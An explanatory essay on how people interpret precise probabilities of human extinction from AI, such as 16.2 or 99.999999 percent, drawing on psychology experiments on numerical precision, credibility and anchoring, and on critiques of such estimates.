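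A simple calculation, which is not Yampolskiy's own, shows how such an argument produces nines. If the chance of a fatal failure is 7 percent every year, the chance of at least one within a century is about 99.9 percent. If the yearly chance is 17 percent, that rises to about 99.999999 percent. The higher yearly figure adds five nines, yet hardly anybody could defend choosing one figure over the other. Extending the period would add more nines without any new evidence about AI.

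A stated probability of doom must also account for the chance that the argument for it is wrong. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that control is impossible, and think the chance of doom is one half if it is possible. Your overall probability of doom is then 99.5 percent. To reach 99.999999 percent, you must believe either that the argument is almost certainly right or that doom is almost certain even if it is wrong. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes claims at that level will be wrong about once in a hundred million claims. It is more natural to read the last few digits as emphasis on "almost certainly".

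### What goes missing in quotation

Most people who state a probability of extinction qualify it, for example with a time period, a condition or the words "at least". Anyone who quotes the figure can drop these qualifiers and leave the number unchanged. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was a greater than 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives his estimate correctly in the text, but its headline omits both "greater than" and the decade. The summary at the top includes "more than" but changes the period to "this decade", which had about four years left.

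Dropping "greater than" turns a minimum into a best guess. Hubinger's statement is compatible with a probability of 50 percent, but "a 10 percent chance" is not. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a minimum. SMARTmania reports that, in a series of video interviews, he put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called even 10 percent absurdly high.

The conditions attached to an estimate matter even more. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agrees with him, but thinks there is an even chance of a slowdown and that a slowdown would cut the risk to 10 percent, has an overall estimate of 40 percent. Quoting that person at 70 percent would overstate their estimate by 30 points. The same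 article gives an estimate of about 50 percent by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but states no period. These figures don't show whether the two men disagree, because 50 percent over all future time could be consistent with a much lower figure for the next three years.

People who quote the surveys usually drop the second half of the event, so "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" becomes "extinction". A respondent might think it quite likely that people will lose control of their future but very unlikely that they will all die. Portfolio warns readers about this. The mean of 16.2 or 18.3 percent covers both outcomes, and nobody can work out from it how much belongs to each.

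Language models can also repeat published figures, without their qualifiers, as if they were new opinions. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models and told them to use as many decimal places as they needed. Their median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower spread than among the researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18 percent of their explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo published polls and other human writing in the training data. Someone who sees "10 percent" in a headline and asks a chatbot whether it is about right may therefore get an answer based on the same polls.

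## Why exact numbers can signal knowledge

A listener who takes "16.2 percent" to mean exactly 16.2 may also conclude that the speaker knows a lot about the subject. People normally give only as much detail as they can support, so a detailed answer probably comes from somebody who knows more. Listeners rarely state this reasoning, but in experiments they often act as if they had followed it. The inference is usually sensible for prices and distances, but it is much harder to defend for the probability of extinction.

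### Why speakers leave digits out

The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation follow unspoken norms and expect others to do the same. Speakers should say only what they know to be true, and should give as much information as the listener needs but no more. *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013) applies these norms to numbers. When a speaker adds a digit, the listener can assume that she knows it and that it matters.

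In a pilot study, Zhang and Schwarz asked 45 people about two reports of a marathon winner's time, one of 2 hours 48 minutes and the other of 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. Although neither report mentioned the runner-up, 82 percent thought the more precise one was more likely to mean that the runner-up had finished close behind. People assumed there was a reason for the extra digits and worked out what it might be.

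*Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?* (Bruza, Welsh and colleagues, 2011) explains a 1995 theory by the psychologists Yaniv and Foster that people who are unsure of an answer have to trade accuracy against informativeness. A wide range is more likely to contain the truth, but it tells the listener less. *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence* (Welsh, Navarro and Begg, 2011) illustrates the problem with two estimates of the height of Mount Everest, "9km" and "8925 metres". The second is closer to the true height, which the paper takes to be 8,844.43 metres. But if each estimate has a margin of half a unit in its last digit, "9km" covers 8.5 to 9.5 km and is right, while "8925 metres" covers a single metre and is wrong.

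Someone who knows more can give a narrower answer at the same risk of being wrong. Suppose a surveyor and a person who half remembers a geography lesson both estimate the height of Everest, and each wants an 80 percent chance of being right. The surveyor might need a range of only ten metres, and the other person a range of two kilometres. As long as both keep to the 80 percent standard, the narrower range shows who knows more. The inference fails if someone is willing to say "8925 metres" with almost no chance of being right, because that answer sounds as informed as the surveyor's.

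Some forecasters try to meet this standard. In the forum post *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, the writer imagines giving a 12 percent chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan within the year. If the figure came off the top of his head, he would not want people to think it was accurate to the nearest percent, and someone might well mock him for claiming such precise foresight.

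### Whether people who know more give finer answers

People tend to be more precise when they know more, but the tendency is weak. Welsh and colleagues showed 40 people in Adelaide a list of facts with four-digit answers, none ending in zero, and then tested them on 20 of the facts. The participants still rounded about half of their answers. They were usually more accurate on the questions where they rounded less, but the correlation averaged only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Precision was more strongly correlated with how confident they said they were, at 0.42.

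Seven of the 40 people never rounded. Their average error was 23.3 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for the others, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues suspect that these seven typed meaningless final digits when they didn't know the answer. In the pilot work, some people had apparently run a finger along the keyboard, entering strings such as 123. Seven people are too few to prove much, but a listener who judged by digits alone would have trusted them most, even though they were less accurate on average.

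Bruza and colleagues gave 307 psychology students questions on Australian football and general knowledge. Students who thought they knew at least as much about football as half of all Australians rounded less, with about 0.17 final zeros per answer, compared with 0.29 for the others. Yet students who rounded more on the football questions did not make reliably larger errors. The correlation between rounding and error was 0.07 for football and 0.24 for general knowledge.

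Even sincere speakers tend to be more precise than their knowledge justifies. When overestimating is worse than underestimating, it makes sense to lower your estimate, and to lower it more the less you know. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* reports that people adjusted their estimates less than they should have, given what they actually knew.

All these questions had answers that a participant could have learned, in some cases a few minutes earlier. Nobody has learned the probability of human extinction in this way. An AI researcher may know far more than her audience about how AI systems work and still be unable to justify another digit in her p(doom). The assumption that someone who knows more can be more exact is therefore the weakest part of the argument when the number is a probability of extinction.

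### Whether listeners trust the finer answer

Listeners infer that people who give exact numbers know more, at least when they have little other information. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer published the best-known experiments in 2014. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, they had 187 undergraduates read ten questions with other people's answers, some as exact as "2,611 miles" and others as rough as "2,600 miles". The students judged people who gave more significant digits to be more confident.

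*Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports a second experiment in which 163 paid participants played a game modelled on *The Price Is Right*, a television show whose contestants guess what things cost. Participants saw suggestions from an audience, such as $60 or $63, and chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They clearly preferred those who gave more precise suggestions.

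The game is better evidence than the questionnaire that people take precision as a sign of knowledge. The undergraduates rated only how confident the answerers were, and people can be confident without knowing much. The players wanted useful advice, so they had no reason to pick someone who seemed confident but ignorant. However, they were choosing among strangers about whom they knew almost nothing except a number. People who hear a p(doom) usually also know who gave it and have heard some of the argument. Experts may also react to an exact number in the opposite way.

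Zhang and Schwarz found that an exact number influences people's estimates more than a round one when a person chose to give it, but not when a computer calculated it. They told 112 people that a DVD drive sold for either $29.75 or $30 and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, people guessed a cost $4.70 below the precise price but $8.20 below the round one. When participants instead watched a computer program supposedly average the prices at three shops, they guessed about $8 below the price whether it was precise or round.

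An earlier explanation for the effect was that people think about an exact price on a finer mental scale, in cents instead of dollars, so their own estimates stay closer to it. If this happened automatically, it should also have happened with the computer's average. Zhang and Schwarz accept that such scales may contribute, but think listeners must first see the extra digits as informative. They had earlier found that precision also had no effect when people doubted the speaker's honesty or competence.

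On this evidence, the ".2" in 16.2 percent should carry no special weight with a listener who knows the figure is a survey average. If a commentator says "I'd put it at 16.2 percent", the digits look like his own choice, and the listener has reason to wonder what he knows. Anyone who repeats the figure without mentioning the survey could accidentally give the same impression.

Extra digits also need to be relevant to the listener's question. Zhang and Schwarz told people that the basketball player LeBron James, fifth in a ranking of shooters, made either 50 or 50.2 percent of his shots. People then guessed the percentage for the player ranked eighth, averaging 41.0 percent after the round figure and 47.3 after the precise one. Precision made no reliable difference to guesses about the player ranked 108th. Likewise, the ".2" in a p(doom) might matter to someone comparing this year's survey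 with last year's but should hardly matter to someone deciding whether to worry about AI.

The experiments were small, with about 25 people in each condition. The basketball percentages were measured frequencies, and no participant had to judge whether a decimal place in a subjective probability could be meaningful.

### National security officials and the illusion of rigour

Intelligence agencies have long worried that numerical probabilities make guesses look scientific. In a 2007 estimate on Iraq, American analysts explained that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this worry on 407 national security officials, most of them senior American military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online.

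The officials read invented scenarios and rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they supported a proposed action. In one scenario, analysts believed that American hostages were in a compound in Syria, and special forces had rehearsed a rescue. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, and others read that there was a 65 percent chance. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, the officials who saw percentages should have been more willing to approve the raid and less willing to wait for more information.

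In a group of 199 officials, average support for a proposed raid was 5.33 when probabilities were given in words and 4.52 when they were given in numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Online participants were also more cautious with numbers. Another 208 officials judged three scenarios, and the format made no reliable difference to their overall support. Friedman and colleagues concluded that numerical probabilities do not push decision makers into risky action, and the evidence for that is good.

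The experiment doesn't rule out that "16.2 percent" creates an illusion of rigour. Every percentage in the scenarios was a multiple of five, so the experiment compared numbers with words, not precise numbers with round ones. Both versions also warned that the analysts' judgements were subjective and their information incomplete, which a headline about p(doom) may not do. Friedman and colleagues measured what people wanted to do, not how scientific they thought the estimates were. They say the extra caution might come from thinking harder about risk or from a dislike of acting on numbers.

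It is also unclear what caution would mean when the risk is extinction from AI. A cautious official might want to delay building more powerful AI, or might want better evidence before restricting it. In the hostage scenario, waiting for more information meant putting off the risky action, but waiting for more information about AI can mean letting risky development continue.

Friedman and colleagues found a problem when people had to produce probabilities themselves. They asked officials and online participants how likely it was that various statements about world affairs were true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases between "remote" and "almost certain". Each answer received a Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. An answer of 90 percent scores 0.01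 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, which means confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

Friedman and colleagues converted all the answers to a common scale and found that the officials who used percentages scored 14 percent worse than those who used words. Their answers were more extreme, averaging 26 points from 50 percent, compared with 19 for those who used words. The least accurate people accounted for most of the gap in scores, and among the more accurate half of each sample the format made no reliable difference. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a later study of 1,894 officials, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

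The people least able to support a confident number were thus most likely to be misled by having to give one. A listener who takes a confident number as a sign of knowledge will sometimes be trusting these people.

### What happens to credibility after the outcome

Whether a numerical forecast helps a speaker's credibility depends on the outcome. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked people to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a share. The adviser told some participants either that it was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so, and told others either that it was "likely" to or that it had "about a 70% chance". Participants then learned whether the share had risen or fallen, and rated the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame he deserved, and how far they would trust him in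 future.

In an experiment with 258 people, Collins and Mandel found that when an adviser gave a low probability of a share rising and it rose anyway, he was more credible if he had used a number instead of "unlikely". When the share fell, he was more credible if he had said "unlikely". The format made no difference for high probabilities. They found the same pattern with another 601 people, using 25 and 75 percent.

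Collins and Mandel attribute this to the advice that verbal probabilities imply. "Unlikely to rise" implies that you shouldn't buy, whereas "a 20 percent chance of rising" draws attention to the possible gain and leaves the advice unclear. An adviser who gives clear advice gains more credibility when it turns out well and loses more when it turns out badly. In the larger experiment, once they allowed for the clarity of the advice and whether it had worked out, the numerical accuracy of the forecast had no further effect on credibility. Participants may not have read the words carefully, since on average they translated "unlikely" as 48 percent.

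People in the experiment gave more credit to a speaker who stated a low number if the unlikely event happened, and to one who said "unlikely" if it didn't. Nobody would be left to give credit after human extinction, so people could judge these speakers only if extinction didn't happen. Someone who said "a 10 percent chance" might therefore look worse in 2040 than a colleague who said "unlikely" and meant the same thing. This is a guess, because the experiment concerned a welcome event and small stakes.

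Collins and Mandel also describe earlier experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in which people rated forecasters before learning the outcome. At that stage, "20%", "10%–30%" and "unlikely" did not differ significantly in credibility. Collins and Mandel doubt that participants had enough information to judge a forecaster. But people who hear a p(doom) must always judge the forecaster without knowing the outcome, so the finding is a reason to doubt that a number alone makes a forecaster of extinction more credible. As in the officials' scenarios, the numbers were round, so the experiments don't show what a decimal would add.

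### Confidence and its usual correction

Precision is one of several cues that make a speaker seem sure. People tend to believe speakers who seem sure, a tendency psychologists call the confidence heuristic. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava has heard from her sister that one is much better, and Ben knows nothing about either. If Ava speaks with more confidence, Ben does well to defer to her even if she never explains her reasons.

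Pulford and colleagues tested this heuristic with pairs of people who had to identify the same target, such as a suspect's face, when only one of them had good evidence. Confidence helped the better-informed partner persuade the other about as well by instant message as face to face. The heuristic applies only when the two people want the same result, so a buyer has no reason to defer to a used-car dealer's confidence, however much the dealer knows about the car.

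Confidence stops helping when people can see that the speaker was wrong. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had 184 people guess strangers' weights from photographs, with help from an adviser who was either about 95 percent or about 30 percent confident. Participants learned the true weight after each of the first five guesses. Confident advisers who were wrong all five times averaged 2.23 for credibility, compared with 2.84 for less confident advisers who were just as wrong. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones were rated higher, at 4.00 compared with 3.67.

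In a second experiment, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues did not tell some participants whether the advice was right, so these participants could not distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. They rated confident advisers as more credible and followed them more closely, moving on average 93 percent of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60 percent of the way towards an unconfident one's. But they did not trust confidence completely. They gave confident advisers an average rating of 3.54, well below the 4.41 given by people who had seen confident advisers be right.

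Other participants could give up one lottery ticket to learn whether the next piece of advice was correct. Errors by confident advisers would have been the most damaging, but 35 percent of participants with a confident adviser ever checked, compared with 53 percent of those with an unconfident one.

### An estimate nobody can check

A contestant who trusts the adviser who said $63 soon learns the actual price. If it is $85, the adviser's exactness counts against him. Oppenheimer warned that the more specific you are, the easier it is to be wrong. People who bluff with exact numbers are eventually found out and others stop listening to them, so precision remains a roughly reliable sign of knowledge.

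There is almost no way to check a stated probability of extinction against what happens. Suppose one speaker gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years, another gives 30 percent, and the ten years pass safely. The first speaker gave survival a 90 percent chance and the second gave it 70 percent, so the outcome favours the first by only nine to seven. If they had said 16 and 16.2 percent, it would favour the first by only 84 to 83.8, and an audience could not tell from this whether the extra digit reflected any knowledge.

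Even if humanity survives, people might disagree about whether the predicted outcome occurred. Friedman (2025) notes that the line between success and failure is subjective for many national security outcomes, which makes it harder to tell whether decision makers were too optimistic. If a p(doom) also covers disempowerment, people could argue for decades about whether humanity's loss of influence was severe or permanent enough to count.

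People don't seem to become more hesitant just because nobody can check their answers. Friedman and colleagues included five questions with no verifiable answer, such as whether senior Pakistani intelligence officers had known where Osama bin Laden was hiding. Answers to these were spread over the scale much like answers to the other questions.

A listener can still look up how a speaker's other forecasts turned out, but this takes more effort than spending a lottery ticket. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, most people with a confident adviser would not spend a ticket to check the adviser's accuracy.

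## When exact numbers signal overreach

Listeners who can't check a forecast can still ask whether anyone could know the answer that exactly. If they decide nobody could, they think less of the speaker for giving the extra digits. An economist who says growth in ten years will be 2.37 percent sounds less competent than one who says "about 2". Psychologists have found this effect in experiments on prices and health risks, though it is often small and some listeners don't show it at all.

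### As precise as the subject allows

This judgement rests on the congruence principle, that a statement should be no more precise than its subject allows. In *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, Budescu and Wallsten (1995) separate the event, the speaker's uncertainty about it, and the words or numbers that express this uncertainty. They reason that the uncertainty can be no more precise than the event, and the statement no more precise than the uncertainty. A weather forecaster can sensibly say there is "a good chance" that the temperature at noon will be above 75°F, but it would be strange to say there is a 70 percent chance that noon will be warm, because nobody has settled what counts as warm.

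Budescu and Wallsten imagine a spinner divided into equal slices to judge how precise someone's uncertainty is. A forecaster might be willing to say that a noon temperature above 75°F is more likely than the pointer stopping in any of three slices out of five, and less likely than its stopping in any of four. If she can't make a similar judgement with ten slices, her uncertainty is too vague for anything finer than "between 60 and 80 percent". Someone who gives 16.2 percent as her own opinion needs a spinner with a thousand slices. She has to feel that extinction is more likely than the pointer stopping in any of 161 slices, and less likely than its stopping in any of 163.

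Many p(doom) figures describe a vague event, because they cover "severe disempowerment" as well as extinction. Budescu and Wallsten's rule is that a probability should be no more precise than the event it describes, so these figures should not be stated to a tenth of a percent, even if the speaker is sure of her estimate.

People seem to follow the principle when they express their own uncertainty. In *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, Juanchich and Sirota found that participants mostly used words when they were unsure because they lacked knowledge, and numbers when the uncertainty came from how often something happens. One participant explained that "it wouldn't be a percentage, it would just be a verbal likely or unlikely". The difference shrank greatly when the researchers held the precision of the uncertainty constant, so vagueness seems to have been the main reason participants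 avoided numbers. Uncertainty about extinction from AI comes mostly from lack of knowledge, so many people would presumably describe it in words if nobody asked them for a percentage.

Professionals who have to give numbers may still put some of what they know into words. In *Vague Knowledge*, Xiao and Zang (2025) found that the tone of financial analysts' reports helped predict errors in, and later revisions to, the analysts' own numerical forecasts. The reports evidently contained useful information that the figures lacked.

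However, audiences often ask for numbers. Budescu and Wallsten describe a survey of 442 students in which 65 percent preferred to give their own opinions in words, while 70 percent preferred to receive other people's as numbers. About a third had both preferences. People who press an AI researcher for her p(doom) may then hold the figure's exactness against her.

*The appeal of vague financial forecasts* (Du, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reports three experiments in which people liked slightly imprecise earnings forecasts best, and liked forecasts less as the range widened further. Du and colleagues think investors first decide whether a single figure or a range suits the subject, then look for the narrowest range that seems reasonable. Investors can get a sense of what is reasonable from a company's past earnings. Nobody can do this with human extinction, so two listeners could both follow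 the congruence principle, wanting precision that suits the subject, and still disagree about whether "16 percent" is too exact.

### House prices to the cent

The most detailed evidence that precision can backfire comes from negotiations. An opening price acts as an anchor, pulling later offers towards it. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) counted 49 earlier studies of precise anchors, all of which found that a more precise price is a stronger anchor. Nearly all the participants in those studies were amateurs. The paper's own five experiments involved 1,320 people, many of whom negotiated for a living.

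In the first experiment, 223 estate agents and 230 people from other professions read a detailed listing for a house. The asking price had between two significant digits (€980,000) and eight (€978,781.63). Some people saw prices slightly above €980,000 rather than below it. Participants then made a counteroffer and stated the most they would pay.

The asking prices differed from the round one by hardly more than €1,000, but amateurs were willing to pay about €30,000 more for each extra digit. On the line that best fits their answers, the most they would pay rose from about €602,000 for the round price to €779,000 for the price with cents. On the curve that best fits the estate agents' answers, their maximum rose from about €641,000 for the round price to €724,000 for a five-digit price such as €978,790, then fell to €616,000 for the price with cents.

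A second experiment, with 207 goldsmiths and jewellers and 225 amateurs, produced the same pattern for a necklace with 817 diamonds. The jewellers' fitted curve also peaked at about five digits.

Estate agents might have found the cents absurd, so the third experiment used whole-euro prices. Agents considered buying a chemical plant for €26,000,000, €25,750,000 or €25,748,637. The fourth experiment compared car salespeople with mechanics, who know cars but rarely negotiate. Both groups considered a used Peugeot priced at €28,000, about €27,830 or about €27,837.63. In the fifth, recruiters heard a job candidate ask for a salary of €48,000, about €47,850 or about €47,842.87. Some participants in the last two experiments also heard reasons for the figure. The table gives the average maximum that each group would pay.

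| Buyers | Round price | Moderately precise | Very precise | Very precise, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents (chemical plant) | €19.64m | €21.95m | €19.85m | not tested |
| Mechanics (car) | €21,875 | €23,285 | €23,586 | €24,222 |
| Salespeople (car) | €22,447 | €23,931 | €20,929 | €23,350 |
| Recruiters (salary) | €41,700 | €43,393 | €42,016 | €43,325 |

With the professionals, a very precise price lost most of the advantage of a moderately precise one. It did about as well as a round price with the estate agents and recruiters. Only the car salespeople offered noticeably less than they did for the round price, and that difference could be chance. If listeners treat probabilities the same way, a speaker who says 16.2 percent to an expert audience should do worse than one who gives a slightly less exact figure, but not necessarily worse than one who gives a very round one.

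The evidence for a difference between experts and amateurs is stronger in all five experiments together than in any one. In both large experiments, the test of whether the experts' answers were more curved than the amateurs' fell short of the usual 0.05 standard of significance (p = 0.067 and p = 0.083). When Loschelder and colleagues pooled their experiments, the difference was clear, though the effects were modest. The steady gain from precision had a correlation of 0.21 among amateurs and almost zero among experts, while the rise and fall had a correlation of almost zero among amateurs and 0.23 among experts.

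### Why the professionals objected

Loschelder and colleagues think experienced negotiators take too much precision as a sign of incompetence, because they have learned that people who know the trade don't open with overly precise prices. Participants rated the seller on four statements, including "The seller made a competent offer" and "The seller proposed a fair price". These ratings statistically accounted for both the steady rise among amateurs and the rise and fall among experts. The rival theory of finer mental scales predicts more precise counteroffers, but this precision did not account for the results.

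The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. A buyer willing to pay more for a house will naturally think the asking price is fairer, so one of the four statements nearly measures willingness to pay again. The more convincing evidence is that the penalty shrank when the seller gave reasons that made him look competent.

The car's owner said he had started from an expert's appraisal and adjusted it for inspections by licensed dealers, a small scratch on the mudguard and long-distance use. Among salespeople who saw the very precise price, this explanation raised the seller's average competence rating from 3.25 to 4.07 on a seven-point scale, and they were willing to pay €2,421 more. But the explanation also contained information about the car. An expert appraisal might have persuaded them to pay more even if the price had been €28,000, and nobody was given the explanation with that price.

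The salary experiment dealt with this problem by having the candidate give reasons at all three levels of precision. He said he had worked out an average salary for the position and adjusted it for his final grade, extra qualifications and internships. These reasons raised the amount recruiters would pay by about €1,300 when his request was very precise and €700 when it was round, but lowered it by €800 when it was moderately precise. This fits the idea that reasons help most when a number would otherwise seem too exact. The evidence is thin, though, because the gain for the very precise request was only marginally significant (p = 0.063).

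A grade and a few internships can't justify the last few digits of €47,842.87, but citing them made the candidate look careful. Loschelder and colleagues leave open whether even an unconvincing reason would have worked. A speaker who says "I multiplied six probabilities and got 5.1 percent" might also avoid the penalty, although multiplying six guesses doesn't make them any better.

### Knowing the trade or knowing the object

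An estate agent who balks at a price of €978,781.63 could be drawing on her knowledge of houses or her experience of negotiating. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* (2019), a preregistered study, separated the two by asking 400 estate agents to negotiate over either a house or a motor yacht. Too much precision backfired in both cases. The agents presumably knew little about yacht prices, so their general negotiating experience seems to have been enough to produce the effect. The mechanics' responses also suggest this, since they knew cars well but weren't put off by a price with cents.

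If this carries over to probabilities, a listener would need experience with forecasts, and a sense of how exact forecasters usually are, to think less of a speaker for saying 16.2 percent. She wouldn't need to know much about AI. A weather forecaster or an insurance actuary might therefore be less impressed by such a figure than an AI researcher who has never checked the accuracy of her own predictions. This is a guess, because no forecasters took part in these experiments.

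Whether a number seems too exact also depends on what the audience is used to. Loschelder and colleagues expect the penalty only where round numbers are more common than precise ones, and they suggest that it may disappear on the stock market, where very precise prices are normal. They also think it probably requires a human opponent whose competence the listener can judge. A forecast of "16 percent" may seem strange to an audience used to "one in ten" but not to one that regularly hears forecasts to the nearest percent.

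### A cancer risk to three decimal places

Asking prices differ from probabilities because a seller sets his own price and so can know it to the cent. The kidney cancer experiment by Witteman and colleagues is closer to p(doom) because its participants judged the percentage chance of something bad happening.

On a six-point scale of believability, the average rating was 4.35 for whole numbers, 4.24 for one decimal place, 4.21 for two and 4.19 for three. Precision explained about 0.3 percent of the variation in ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.003). The average fell by 0.16 points from whole numbers to three decimal places, while individual ratings typically differed from the average by more than a point, so the effect would matter to few speakers.

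The decimals also made the risk feel slightly larger. Participants rated it on a slider from 0 ("extremely small") to 1 ("extremely large"), and the average was 0.21 for whole numbers and 0.26 for three decimal places. Witteman and colleagues tested only figures close to 2 percent and don't know whether larger percentages have the same effect. If they do, someone who says 16.2 percent instead of 16 might lose a little credibility and make the danger feel a little greater.

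Whole numbers had a clearer advantage in memory. After an unrelated survey that took about ten minutes, 93 percent of recalled whole numbers were exactly right, compared with 83 percent of figures with one decimal place, 70 percent with two and 43 percent with three. This comparison puts decimals at a disadvantage, since 2.133 has four digits to remember and 2 has only one. Witteman and colleagues therefore also applied a looser standard, counting any answer within 50 percent of the original (about 1 to 3 percent) as correct. By this standard, 96 percent of whole numbers and 94 or 95 percent of decimals were correct.

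The odds ratios make this small gap look bigger. The odds of remembering a whole number approximately were 24 to 1 (96 right for every 4 wrong), and the odds for a figure with one decimal place were about 16 to 1, a ratio of 0.65. The ratios for two and three decimal places were 0.70 and 0.61. A difference of a percentage point or two hardly matters for one listener, but it could matter slightly when newspapers repeat a figure to millions of people.

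Participants then received a second estimate with a different number of decimal places and compared the two. Most saw no difference. Eighty percent called the estimates equally believable, and 69 percent called them equally scientific. The less precise estimate seemed more believable to 11 percent of participants and the more precise one to 9 percent, but 20 percent found the more precise estimate more scientific, compared with 11 percent for the less precise one. A few participants apparently thought the extra digits made an estimate more scientific but not more believable.

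Witteman and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they were with numbers, and found no sign that the more numerate ones reacted differently to decimals. But the overall effect of decimals was so small that a difference between groups would have been hard to detect. The result also doesn't contradict the negotiation experiments, because being good with percentages is different from having years of experience hearing cancer forecasts.

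### When an extra digit helps

Collins and Mandel write that precision can work as a cue to expertise unless it seems unwarranted. Across the experiments, whether it seems unwarranted appears to depend on who is listening, how knowable the quantity is, and whether the speaker gives reasons. This is an interpretation of the results, since no single experiment varied all three.

The effect of experience is clearest in the price experiments. Amateurs rewarded every additional digit, even the cents, and rated the seller as more competent for it, while professional negotiators were impressed by added digits only up to a point. Like the amateurs, the players in the guessing game who picked advisers with exact answers had no professional experience to guide them.

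Experience cannot explain why ordinary Americans gave slightly lower ratings to a cancer risk with decimals, while ordinary Germans gave higher ratings to a house seller whose asking price included cents. The most likely reason is that somebody could know the exact value of a price, a distance or a marathon time, but nobody can know their own risk of cancer that exactly. The experimenters also asked different questions, which may explain some or all of the difference. A buyer decides how much to pay and may be pulled towards a number without considering whether to believe it, whereas Witteman and colleagues asked about belief directly.

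Giving reasons helped the car seller and the job candidate, but a more thorough method doesn't always impress people. In Witteman and colleagues' study, some participants answered 17 questions before seeing their risk and others answered 11. The longer questionnaire made the result seem slightly more accurate but not reliably more believable. The researchers suspect that even the shorter one was long enough to satisfy people.

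### 16.2 percent, 16 percent, one in six and 99.999999 percent

None of these experiments used a probability of extinction, so applying them to p(doom) figures requires inference. The probability of extinction seems about as hard to know as anything people put numbers on, which makes the kidney cancer experiment a better guide than the price experiments. On that basis, a general audience should find "16.2 percent" slightly less believable than "16 percent" when a speaker offers it as her own opinion. Experienced forecasters would probably react more strongly, and she would struggle to justify the decimal to them.

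The speaker can avoid most of this by saying the figure is an average of survey responses, which anyone with the responses can calculate. Statisticians may still object to the last digit, but they would have less reason to think she claims to know the future to a tenth of a percent.

"16 percent" is harder to judge. It has no decimals, as Witteman and colleagues recommend, but it is an unusual choice when 15 was available. To people who routinely forecast to the nearest percent, it probably sounds normal and perhaps well considered, much as €978,790 did to the estate agents. For other readers, a sentence about how she reached it would help.

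"One in six" is the least likely of the four to seem too exact. Ord gave it with a wide margin of error and a book-length argument, so an experienced listener has little precision to object to. Amateurs gave a small advantage to sellers who named more precise prices, so Ord's less exact figure might be slightly less persuasive to an inexperienced audience, though that advantage may not exist for a quantity nobody can look up.

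At the other extreme, Yampolskiy's 99.999999 percent has eight digits, as many as the house price that put off the estate agents. Budescu and Wallsten's spinner would need a hundred million slices to distinguish it from certainty. A listener who accepts Yampolskiy's argument may accept "almost certain", but experienced forecasters would probably still object to the digits. That objection would be hard to separate from disbelief in the prediction itself, because each nine Yampolskiy adds also cuts humanity's implied chance of survival by a factor of ten. Loschelder and colleagues, by contrast, added digits while keeping the price nearly the same.

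## The charge that extinction probabilities are made up

Some critics object to "about one in six" as strongly as to 16.2 percent, because they think nobody has grounds for any figure. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, you would ask for their evidence. They think people have forgotten to do this in the debate about AI.

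Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. She can count similar past cases, calculate from a theory they both accept, or point to her record of accurate forecasts. For extinction from AI, they say, there are no similar cases and no theory, and nobody's record on other questions is relevant. They conclude that the figures must be guesses, which differ by factors of a hundred or more. Because a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, they argue that it shouldn't restrict AI based on such figures.

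This conclusion is narrower than the claim that "p(doom) is made up". Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind researchers forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they think the forecasts may help companies. They object to using them to set public policy, especially to justify burdensome measures such as restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download.

### No past cases to count

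An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash by looking at how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are her reference class, the past cases on which she bases the estimate. She could count everyone in the same city, or only people of the same age with the same kind of car, and no rule makes one choice correct. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that her estimate might vary by 20 percent or so depending on the class she chooses, which an insurance company can tolerate.

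Political events are harder. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to wider classes, such as failed negotiations and countries withdrawing from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this approach can work for politics. For extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

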